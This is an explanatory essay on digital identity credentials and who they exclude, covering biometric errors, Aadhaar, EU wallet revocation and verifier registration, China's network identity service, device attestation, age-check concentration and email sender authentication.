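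The phones that hold credentials are also getting harder to afford. At the end of 2025, the cheapest internet-enabled handset cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of a month's income, and 76% in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to GSMA (2026). Memory prices then more than doubled in about six months and rose another 80–90% in the next quarter, to over three and a half times their level in the third quarter of 2025. The GSMA blames demand from data centres for AI, the same technology that is making voices cheaper to copy.

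### People whose faces don't match

Face-matching software can fail to match two photos of the same person, a false rejection that shuts out the credential's real owner. It can also accept someone else as the owner, which is called a false match.

A 2019 NIST study found that most face-recognition algorithms were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. False-match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, and many algorithms had higher rates for Asian and Black faces than for white ones. False-rejection rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In that study, unequal accuracy was more of a security problem than an exclusion problem, because people in the worse-served groups could usually still get in but were easier to impersonate.

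The software has improved since then. In slides with results up to 2026, NIST reports broad and lasting reductions in false rejections, but warns that organisations may keep using old algorithms. An applicant's chances depend on the software the issuer bought, as well as on the lighting and the camera.

They also depend on why the match failed. Suppose the software falsely rejects 3% of people on each attempt. If the failures are due to chance, such as a badly lit photo, only about one person in 37,000 will fail three times in a row. But if they have a lasting cause, such as a facial injury since the enrolment photo, the same 3% will fail however often they try. Those people need a staff member who can make an exception.

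### How small failures add up

The example below follows 1,000 Americans aged 65 and over and 1,000 aged 30 to 49 through all five steps. The smartphone rates come from Pew, and the others are assumptions.

| Step | Share who pass | Left of 1,000 aged 65+ | Left of 1,000 aged 30–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has papers the issuer accepts | 98% | 980 | 980 |
| Owns a smartphone | 79% (65+), 97% (30–49) | 774 | 951 |
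| Completes enrolment | 95% | 735 | 903 |
| Passes the face check | 98% | 721 | 885 |
| Can recover the credential after a loss | 98% | 706 | 867 |

No step excludes more than 5% of the younger group, but together they exclude 13%. In the older group, 29% end up without a credential, mostly because they have no smartphone.

Multiplying the rates assumes that failing one step doesn't change a person's chance of failing another. The share of the older group left out would be 21% if the failures overlapped completely and 32% if nobody failed more than one step. Some overlap is likely, since a person too poor to replace lost papers may also be too poor to buy a phone. Overlap reduces the number of people left out, but it also means that many of them would still be left out if only one step were fixed.

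When more younger people get credentials, older people without them can end up worse off. In the earlier example with 10 impostors among 1,000 senders, the receiver stopped listening to unverified messages once more than 81% of genuine senders had credentials. If most of a company's callers are aged 30 to 49 and 87% of them have credentials, the company will pass that point and stop listening to unverified callers, including the 294 of every 1,000 older people who couldn't get a credential.

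### What happened in India

India's Aadhaar system is the largest test of biometric identity. A resident gives fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph and receives a 12-digit number. Shops that sell subsidised grain can then check a customer's fingerprint against the central record before handing over the ration. Ford notes that more than a billion people use Aadhaar, which shows that biometric enrolment can work on a huge scale, but that the system has also failed to include some people.

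*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), by the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, describes a randomised experiment with this check in the state of Jharkhand, in a programme with 15 million beneficiaries. Requiring the check did not by itself reduce the amount of grain that went missing, and it slightly raised the cost of collecting rations for the average beneficiary. People who had not previously registered an ID with the programme received 10% less on average. That could mean that everyone in this group lost a little or, far worse, that a few households lost everything.

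The state later used the shops' electronic records to decide how much grain to send them. Much less grain then went missing, but beneficiaries also received significantly less. A government that reports the state's savings from this reform but not the losses to honest people will make the system look better than it was.

The Indian government says nobody should lose benefits for this reason. The Aadhaar Act of 2016 requires that people without a number be offered another way to identify themselves, and officials have told shops to make exceptions when a fingerprint check fails. But customers may have to persuade the shopkeeper to follow that instruction.

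Aadhaar's defenders also credit it with bringing people into the banking system. The share of Indian adults with a bank account rose from about 35% in 2011 to 80% in 2017, and Aadhaar made it much cheaper for banks to check new customers. But the government was also running a campaign to open free accounts during part of that period, so it is hard to know how much of the rise Aadhaar caused.

In 2018 India's Supreme Court allowed the government to keep requiring Aadhaar for welfare, but struck down the requirement to link it to phone numbers and bank accounts. The problems found in Jharkhand could still arise with phone lines, since many people who lack a phone or papers have no official to complain to when a stranger's software blocks their call.

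### People whom the averages hide

Refugees may have left their papers behind, and asking their home government to confirm who they are could put them or their relatives in danger. Ford points out that any test based on citizenship excludes stateless people and many refugees. South Korea's real-name rule also excluded foreigners without a registration number.

Websites that relied on the EU's identity wallet could also exclude most of the world. Porcelli proposes admitting only visitors that a person vouches for, and defines a "person" as someone with identity data that an EU member state issues to its residents. Even if all 450 million EU residents had a wallet, they would make up only about 7% of the 6.3 billion people whom the ITU counts as internet users. A site could accept issuers from elsewhere, but each would need a reliable way to enrol people, and some countries have none. However,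 Porcelli notes that the puzzles websites use to keep out programs have become harder for people, so a wallet would help some EU residents whom those puzzles exclude.

For homeless people, recovering a lost credential may be the hardest step. Suppose someone with a stable home loses a phone every three years and restores the credential in a week. They are without it 0.6% of the time. If someone sleeping rough loses a phone twice a year and needs a month each time to replace it and the papers, they are without a credential about 17% of the time, or two months a year. Both would appear in a survey as credential owners. Recovery is also harder for the 29% of Americans in the lowest income group who have a smartphone but no home broadband, because losing the phone may cut off the connection they need to recover the credential.

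A prisoner who isn't allowed a smartphone can't present a credential from a digital wallet. The prison could confirm that a call comes from an inmate, which may be enough for a relative. But this would work poorly for an inmate who wants to tell a reporter about mistreatment by the guards.

Some disabled people can't hold a phone steady, line up their face with a camera or provide a readable fingerprint. A helper could complete these checks for them, but the service may suspect that the credential was stolen or rented. *The Digital Identity Event Horizon* (Diehm and Royer, 2025), a report from the research group New Design Congress, finds that cryptographically secure identities make legal delegation more complicated. It calls for identity systems to include rules for guardians and for transferring control.

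A trans person's documents may show an old name, sex or photograph. If the state won't change the record, every full identity check forces them to explain the mismatch to a stranger, who may refuse them or treat them badly. A credential that shows only the fact a service needs, such as being over 18, would avoid this at most services. But the person would still have to enrol, and the issuer compares the documents with the applicant at that stage.

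Ownership figures also don't show whether people control their own phones. Diehm and Royer criticise designers for assuming that each device has one user, when relatives, partners and neighbours in much of the world share phones. ITU's *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025) gives the example of a child who goes online with a parent's phone. When a wallet recognises only one person, sharing a phone by choice is mainly inconvenient. Sharing is dangerous if a controlling partner knows a woman's passcode, because he may be able to use her credentials to impersonate her, or watch her use them to contact a shelter. A parent can have similar power over a teenager.

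### Whether identification narrows or widens access

Diehm and Royer argue that digital identity makes societies brittle because so much depends on it that one flaw or successful deception can do damage in many places at once. They add that attackers often need no technical skill, because they can deceive or coerce the people who use the system.

The same argument applies to people who lose a credential. Suppose a person uses ten services, each with its own login, and each login has a 1% chance of failing in a given month. On average, the person loses access to a tenth of a service that month, and losing all ten at once is practically impossible if the failures are unrelated. If one credential with the same failure rate opens all ten services, the average loss is the same, but one person in a hundred loses access to all ten for that month.

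Their main example is Estonia, often held up as a model of digital identity. In 2014 an expert at the country's police and border guard said there had been no fraud in twelve years. That October, the ID card system acquired a flaw that weakened the cryptography of more than 750,000 cards and went undetected for three years. This is good evidence that a national system can have a single point of failure, but nothing in their account shows that criminals used the flaw.

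Their evidence on fraud is weaker. They cite a 25% annual rise in Estonian fraud cases and losses of €21.5 million in 2023, but fraud also rose in countries without such a system. The losses come to about €16 per resident, while Americans reported losing about $47 per person to fraud in 2025. These figures cover different years and kinds of fraud, so they can't show that Estonia's ID cards protect people, but they do make it hard to argue from the size of the losses that the cards made Estonia unusually vulnerable.

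Some evidence suggests that credentials can also include people. The World Bank describes how Thailand linked digital IDs to bank and e-wallet accounts so that informal workers, who might otherwise have been hard for the state to find or pay, could apply online for emergency cash and receive it directly. The Bank helps finance identity systems, so it has an interest in presenting them well, but its example is plausible because the ID gave people a new way to reach a service.

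Other figures in favour of identification are harder to interpret, because they measure the harm done by requiring an ID as well as the value of having one. In the countries Women's World Banking studied, 32% of women without an ID said they couldn't get financial support from the government and 25% said they couldn't get medical care. An ID would help these women, but so would a clinic that treated patients without asking for one.

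The effect of requiring callers to show a credential depends on whether people still answer calls from strangers. If they do, the requirement can only reduce the number of callers who get through. If they don't, a credential could help a rural clinic reach patients who ignore its calls, but it does not help a patient who has no credential and needs to call the clinic.

### Other ways in, and what they cost

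Making the existing process easier to reach weakens security the least, because applicants still have to pass the same checks. Women's World Banking recommends sending registration teams to rural areas, waiving fees and employing female staff where local custom calls for it. These measures help people who live far from an office, but not people whose documents don't exist.

Free phones would help people who are held back only by price. The GSMA estimated that a $20 smartphone could be affordable for about 2.2 billion people with mobile coverage, but says that rising memory prices have put the $20 price out of reach. Governments could pay the difference, at a growing cost. If the phones they bought soon stopped receiving updates, they would be less secure. A free phone also does little to help someone communicate freely if their partner takes it or insists on having the passcode.

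Credentials can work without a smartphone. Eichholtzer lists QR codes on paper, wallets on SIM cards and wallets in the cloud as ways to avoid what she calls "the smartphone trap", and describes a national ID in Benin that uses QR codes and works offline. A verifier can scan the code and check the issuer's signature without an internet connection. But a photocopy of the code would scan as well as the original, so the verifier also has to compare the holder with a photograph or ask for a secret. A clerk can do this in person, but someone on a video call would again have to judge a face on a screen, so paper is weakest against the remote impersonation that credentials are supposed to stop.

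SIM-based wallets are more useful for calls, because they could work on basic phones. Pew found that 14% of Americans aged 65 and over have a mobile phone that isn't a smartphone. If all of them could use a SIM-based wallet, the number with a working credential in the example would rise from 706 to 832 in 1,000. But a basic phone can't check its user's face, so a thief who has the phone and knows the PIN would pass as the owner. A cloud wallet lets people who share a phone keep separate accounts, but it has to identify them by something they can remember or carry, and a break-in at the provider could expose many people at once.

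When documents don't exist, someone who knows the applicant can vouch for them. A social worker could confirm that a homeless man is who he says he is, much as witnesses did before people had seals. NIST's trusted referees can already make this kind of judgment. But fraudsters can choose who vouches for them. If one person in a hundred would lie for money, two randomly chosen vouchers would both lie only once in 10,000 cases, but a fraudster will look for two who are willing. Capping how many people each voucher can support and suspending those who support impostors would limit the damage, but both rules also make honest vouchers more cautious about helping strangers.

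Ford also objects that systems based on vouching let a person build several identities by meeting separate groups of people, each of which honestly vouches for a different name. Preventing this requires checks so strict that they invade privacy and exclude people with few connections. Ford's pseudonym parties need neither vouching nor documents, but a mother can't use them to confirm that a caller is her daughter.

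Diehm and Royer want lawmakers to require alternatives to biometric checks, and human staff on the most important routes to getting or restoring access. Such a law would stop a company from closing its staffed counter to save money, but the counter would attract fraudsters if it were easier to get past than the wallet. Suppose the wallet lets through 1% of impostors and the counter 5%. Even if only one honest customer in twenty uses the counter, all the impostors could go there, and 5% of them would get through.

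Companies can limit fraud while still serving people who have no digital credential. They can delay large payments, call back on a known number or set lower limits on new accounts until those accounts have a record. These measures mean that people who prove their identity at a counter wait longer than those who use a digital wallet. The delay matters little to someone opening an account, but it matters a great deal to someone who urgently needs to reach a stranger.

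## Who controls the credentials

If a clerk refuses a credential, its holder can try another counter. If the issuer revokes it, every counter will refuse it. The more often people need a credential to be heard, the more power this gives to anyone who can withhold it, even if they never learn what the holder wanted to say. That power comes from four kinds of decision:

| Decision | Who makes it for the EU wallet | Whom one decision can cut off |
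|---|---|---|
| Granting or revoking a credential | The provider of the state's identity data | One person |
| Approving devices and software | Certification bodies and issuers, and in practice phone makers | Everyone with that wallet or type of phone |
| Letting verifiers ask | National registrars | One website or company |
| Listing trusted issuers and wallets | Member states, whose reports the European Commission publishes | Everyone who relies on that issuer or wallet |

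### Revoking an identity

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2977* allows only the provider that issued a person's identity data to revoke that data. The provider must do so if the holder asks, if the wallet loses its approval, or in any other situation listed in the provider's own published policy. The regulation sets no limit on what that policy may include.

The provider has to tell the holder about a revocation within 24 hours and give its reasons. It can't undo the revocation, so someone who proves it was a mistake still has to get new identity data. The regulation doesn't mention a right of appeal, although national law may provide one. Some details may change, since the EDPS's *Formal comments on the draft implementing regulation as regards applicable standards* (2026) concern an update to the wallet's technical standards.

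Anonymity doesn't protect people from revocation. In the token system that Porcelli proposes, a person whose identity data the state has revoked can't collect new tokens. Those already on her phone work until the issuer next changes its key. If the key changes every 30 days, her tokens will last another 15 days on average. The state can't use the tokens to discover that she is a critic, but if it already knows, it can cut her off without tracing any tokens.

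Georgia Tech's *Papers, Please*, a summary of research on age checks, raises the same concern about digital driving licences in the United States. The technical standard for these licences has to allow revocation but doesn't specify how it should work. The researchers warn that if the system is poorly designed, a government could end someone's internet access by invalidating their ID.

A state may also have to withdraw everyone's wallet at once. The EU's main wallet law, as published on EUR-Lex, requires a member state to suspend its wallets if a security breach makes them unreliable. If the state doesn't fix the problem within three months, it must withdraw them. This is a sensible response to forgery, but it would leave honest people without a wallet.

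Few Europeans have a digital identity wallet to lose yet. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 member states had launched one. Member states have until December 24, 2026, to do so, but a Latvian official quoted in Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) said that practically no country would meet the deadline.

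### Deciding who may ask

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/848* (2025) requires a company to register, in the country where it is established, what data it will request. The country publishes that information online. These rules on verifiers take effect on December 24, even where there is no wallet.

Registration protects users from companies that ask for too much data, but it also gives a national registrar power over websites. The registrar may suspend a verifier that gives inaccurate information, requests more data than it declared or breaks the law in its role as a verifier. It must first weigh the harm a suspension would cause to users and the verifier, but it may act without warning. If a forum that criticises the government used wallets to check that its members are people, a suspension would force it to find another method or stop checking.

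The forum would at least have to be told within 24 hours why the registrar had suspended it and how to appeal. In this respect the rules protect people less than websites, since a person whose identity data an issuer revokes is entitled only to the reasons.

### Keeping the list of issuers

A verifier can check an issuer's signature only if it knows which issuers to trust, so somebody has to keep a list. *A Decentralised Digital Identity Architecture* (Goodell and Aste, 2019) uses the companies that vouch for websites' identities as an example of what can go wrong. Some large ones have suffered security breaches, and governments have at times taken control of others. Google has responded by publishing a list of the companies it doesn't trust.

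Removing a bad issuer from the list harms its honest holders. If an issuer has a million holders and 1,000 of them are impostors, removing it stops the impostors but also cuts off 999,000 honest people. The list keeper could reduce the harm by giving honest holders time to enrol elsewhere, but the impostors could keep using their credentials during that time.

Porcelli leaves open who should maintain the list for his system and how quickly they should remove a dishonest issuer. If each website kept its own list, no single authority could cut off an issuer everywhere, but small websites would probably copy a large company's list.

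### China's network identity

In China, the state holds most of these powers. Since 2017, its Cybersecurity Law has required companies to refuse phone lines, posting and messaging to people who won't give their real identity. Users can still choose a screen name, but the company has to know who they are.

In July 2025, the police ministry and five other government bodies launched a national service that changes who holds this information. A person proves their identity to a state platform and receives a "network number", which contains no personal details, and a matching certificate. When the person uses these to open an account, the company asks the state platform to confirm who they are. According to 羊城晚报's *什么是网号、网证* (2026), an explainer from a Guangzhou newspaper, the company gets only the result of the check unless it has a legal duty to keep identity details. It can't ask the user for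 those details separately unless a law requires them or the user agrees.

People have more privacy from companies when websites keep only the results of identity checks. The hackers who stole 35 million South Koreans' registration numbers would have found less to steal under such a system. But the state platform has to take part in each check, so its operator could record which services a person uses. With an EU wallet, verifiers don't have to contact the issuer.

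In *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年* (2026), an article on the Hangzhou news site 杭州网, the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau reports that 40 million people, about 3% of the population, had enrolled in China's national online identity service by July 2026. The service had by then carried out 280 million checks, or seven per enrolled person, for more than 530 apps and websites. WeChat, Taobao, Douyin and the six largest state banks all accept it.

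Enrolment is officially voluntary, and the low numbers suggest most people still manage without it. But 25 laws, regulations and policy documents now mention the service. Eight issued in the past year mention it or encourage organisations to use it first. If companies follow that advice, people may find it harder to refuse, even though no law requires them to enrol.

Officials also credit the service with reducing fraud. 光明网's *《国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法》实施一周年* (2026), a report on a national news site, says that the service has curbed ticket scalping at the National Museum and stopped people from sitting exams for others, but gives no figures for either. Officials also want to deal with accounts that are registered under a real name but used by somebody else, which suggests that years of real-name rules had not stopped people from lending or selling accounts.

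A draft law that the police ministry published in January 2026 would let authorities punish offenders by blacklisting them and ordering companies to restrict their access. Someone who had only failed an identity check would get an automatic review and could regain access by passing it. *全文｜分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定* (2026), published in November on the Beijing news site 京报网, sets out new national rules on mutual recognition between distributed digital identity systems. Wider recognition would let people use one identity in more places, but would also make losing it more serious.

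### Phones that Apple and Google approve

A person can have a valid credential and still be unable to use it because an app rejects their phone. Device attestation works roughly like this:

1. When the phone starts, protected hardware records which operating system it has loaded.
2. An app asks for evidence about the phone and its software.
3. On most Android phones, Google assesses the evidence and returns a verdict. On iPhones, Apple vouches that a genuine copy of the app is running on an Apple device.
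4. The company behind the app decides whether to accept the phone.

Companies have good reasons to check the phone that holds a credential. Malicious software could use the credential without its owner noticing, and a fraudster could run thousands of simulated phones on a few computers. But the result of Google's check depends partly on whether Google has certified the operating system, which is different from whether the phone is secure. GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for security and privacy, generally fails the level of the check that many apps require, while an old certified phone that no longer gets security updates may pass.

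An app developer could accept GrapheneOS by checking the hardware's evidence directly instead of relying on Google's verdict. But the developer would have to keep its own list of acceptable systems, and it has little commercial reason to do that for so few users. iPhone owners have even less choice, because Apple doesn't let them install another operating system.

Attestation also restricts access on the web, but less strictly. Porcelli notes that Apple devices can skip some websites' puzzles by presenting a token that certifies the device. People with other devices may still have to solve them, even though the token doesn't show that a person is using the Apple device.

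Phone makers also affect how private a credential can be. Slamanig explains that the secure hardware in phones supports only a few kinds of digital signature. The signatures cryptographers recommended for anonymous EU credentials are not among them. Researchers at Google and Microsoft have worked around this with zero-knowledge proofs based on signatures phones already support. Wallet makers could therefore offer more privacy without waiting for new chips, but the proofs are more complicated to build.

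### One company behind most of the age checks

*Papers, Please* (Minocha, Sheridan and colleagues, 2026) found that one company serves more than 60% of the sites that verify age in some American states. In August 2025 the researchers visited the home pages of a million popular websites through connections in Georgia and Texas, which required age checks for sites with a lot of sexual content, and New York, which did not. They searched the pages for signs of more than 60 verification companies and compared the roughly 780,000 sites they could load from all three states.

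| | Georgia | Texas | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with a verification company | 1,650 | 1,602 | 619 |
| Sites using Yoti | 991 | 994 | 45 |
| Yoti's share | 60% | 62% | 7% |

This is a share of websites, not of people or checks, and much of it may reflect decisions by two customers. From patterns in the pages' code, the researchers infer that Hammy Media runs 701 of the 991 Yoti sites in Georgia and Multi Media, LLC runs another 214. Without those two operators, Yoti would have 76 of the remaining 735 sites, or about 10%. The researchers' software also missed some sites that use Yoti, so the true numbers may be higher.

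Someone Yoti wrongly rejects could therefore lose access to hundreds of sites, but might have other options, because the sites that seem to belong to Multi Media also use two other verification companies. The researchers also detected age checks on only about 14% of the sites that label themselves as adult, in both Georgia and Texas. Yoti's power would grow if more sites complied or if more states required checks for social media.

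Concentration also increases the damage from a privacy failure. The researchers found that Yoti's credit-card check revealed to the payment company Stripe which site the person was trying to visit. Yoti has since said it fixed this, but the researchers have not confirmed the fix. According to a July 2026 draft at the IETF (2026), an internet standards body, requiring credentials on every platform could create large stores of sensitive data at central companies, where one breach would expose many people.

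In 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld Texas's law by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that websites and verification companies have "every incentive to assure users of their privacy". But the website chooses the verification company, which weakens that incentive. A user who distrusts Yoti, for example, can't switch to a competitor unless the site offers one.

### How email came to have gates

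Email shows that an open channel can acquire gates without any law requiring credentials. Anyone with a mail server can send a message to anyone else, and originally a sender could put any address in the "From" line. Three additions now help receivers detect false ones:

- With SPF, the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- With DKIM, the sending server signs each message, and the receiving server checks the signature against a key the domain has published.
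- With DMARC, the domain's owner tells receivers what to do if a message fails these checks or if the domain that passed doesn't match the "From" line.

Anyone can use these open standards for free, but they show only that a message came from a particular domain. A fraudster can register a similar-looking domain and pass all three checks, so mail providers also judge senders by reputation, based on a domain or server's sending history and how often recipients report its messages as spam.

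Since February 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends its users about 5,000 or more messages a day to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC and keep spam reports below 0.3%. Smaller senders need SPF or DKIM. Google later reported a 65% drop in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users. The drop shows that many senders complied or stopped sending, but it doesn't measure how much fraud the rules prevented.

Reputation is a harsher test for small senders even if a provider treats everyone alike. Suppose the 0.3% limit on spam reports applied to everyone, and each recipient had a 0.1% chance of reporting a legitimate message. A single report would put a club that sends a newsletter to 200 people over the limit, and the club would have an 18% chance of getting at least one. A company that sends a million messages would expect about 1,000 reports and would almost never reach its limit of 3,000. The provider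 could wait for more data before judging the club, but until then the club would have no reputation to help get its messages delivered.

The evidence on small senders consists largely of individual complaints. The engineer Carlos Fenollosa gave up running his own mail server in 2022 after 23 years, saying that large providers blocked or discarded his messages even though he followed the technical rules. His experience shows that technical skill may not be enough to get mail delivered. Outsiders can't easily measure how common the problem is, because a provider can put a message in the spam folder without telling the sender.

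Most small senders pay a large email company to send their messages. They can still reach recipients, but they depend on that company's rules and reputation. Small credential issuers could become dependent on large ones in the same way if few verifiers accepted their credentials.

### The case for having gatekeepers

Gatekeepers are also needed to revoke stolen credentials quickly and remove issuers that sell false ones. They can also be held responsible. Regulators were able to fine Lingo Telecom after it gave the fake Biden calls its highest grade. Without an identifiable company to fine, victims would have had even less chance of redress.

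If email is a guide, large receivers would still decide whose messages to accept even without official gatekeepers. A small sender would have no general right to an explanation, whereas a verifier suspended under the EU rules does. A public gatekeeper with published rules may therefore be easier to challenge than a private one, if the courts are independent of the government.

That condition is the main weakness in the argument. A register that helps a democratic government stop companies from collecting too much data could help a later government find and suspend hostile websites. Limits on gatekeepers therefore have to work even when the people in charge don't want them to.

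### Which limits would work

Having several issuers protects people only if the issuers are independent. If three issuers each wrongly revoke 1% of credentials a year and their mistakes are unrelated, only one person in a million loses all three credentials in the same year. But if the mistakes come from a state identity record that all three issuers rely on, one person in a hundred loses all three. Porcelli's token issuers would have this problem within each country, because they would all check the same state identity data.

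Goodell and Aste want people to be able to hold several identities with no link between them. They argue that if someone can prove a link between two records, others can force them to reveal it. Separate identities would make it harder to exclude a person from every service at once. They would also let a banned abuser return under another name, so a forum that needs to count each person once couldn't accept such identities without some other limit.

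A right of appeal is most useful if the person keeps access while the appeal is under way. A candidate who loses access and wins the appeal six weeks later has still missed a four-week election campaign. Access can't continue if a thief may have the credential, which is a good reason to treat security problems differently from other grounds for revocation. On those other grounds, an issuer could give notice and wait for an independent decision before revoking the credential, though the EU regulation doesn't require this.

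The EU's ban on excessive data requests may be weaker in practice than its text suggests. Verifiers may not request data they haven't declared, and they must accept a pseudonym unless EU or national law requires identification. But a company could declare a long list of data it doesn't need, and the ban would then depend on registrars noticing. The rules also let each country decide whether to issue the certificates that allow a wallet to warn its owner about undeclared requests. In *EUDI Wallet a wallet full of loopholes*, the digital rights group epicenter.works argued that registration is pointless if countries implement the rules badly. It also objected that an early design let police trace pseudonyms to legal identities.

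Open standards let anyone build a wallet or issue credentials, but they don't require anyone to accept them. Email's standards have always been open, and GrapheneOS can produce evidence in Android's published format, but services can still reject messages or devices that follow the standards. Requiring large services to accept any wallet or device that passes an independent security test would do more. EU law partly does this. When very large platforms ask users to log in, they must accept certified wallets from users who choose to use one.

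The wallet law also prohibits restricting access to services or jobs for people who don't use a wallet, or putting them at a disadvantage. This is close to the "don't use" rule that Peppet considers the most effective defence against unravelling. However, a service can comply by accepting another form of identification, such as a passport, so the law doesn't protect people who refuse to identify themselves at all.

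Wallets that don't report each use to the issuer would remove the easiest way to track people. EU law forbids wallet providers from collecting usage data they don't need to run the service. epicenter.works' *eIDAS quick analysis* (2024) welcomed a change that kept usage records on people's own devices. An earlier draft would have let wallet operators see those records.

But an issuer that receives no reports may still trace people with a verifier's help. Slamanig describes the problem in an early version of the EU design. The issuer scrambles each attribute, such as a name or birth date, and signs the whole list. The holder then unscrambles only the attributes a verifier needs. Every verifier also sees the same signature, so two verifiers can compare signatures and recognise the same person. Holders can prevent this by using a new signed copy for each visit, but the issuer can still recognise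 any copy a verifier hands over.

That falls short of the wallet law, which requires a technical design that prevents anyone from tracking or linking a person's transactions without permission. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (September 2026) reported that digital rights groups had warned the safeguards were not ready. Zero-knowledge proofs would stop the issuer and verifier from matching their records, but the issuer could still revoke the credential.
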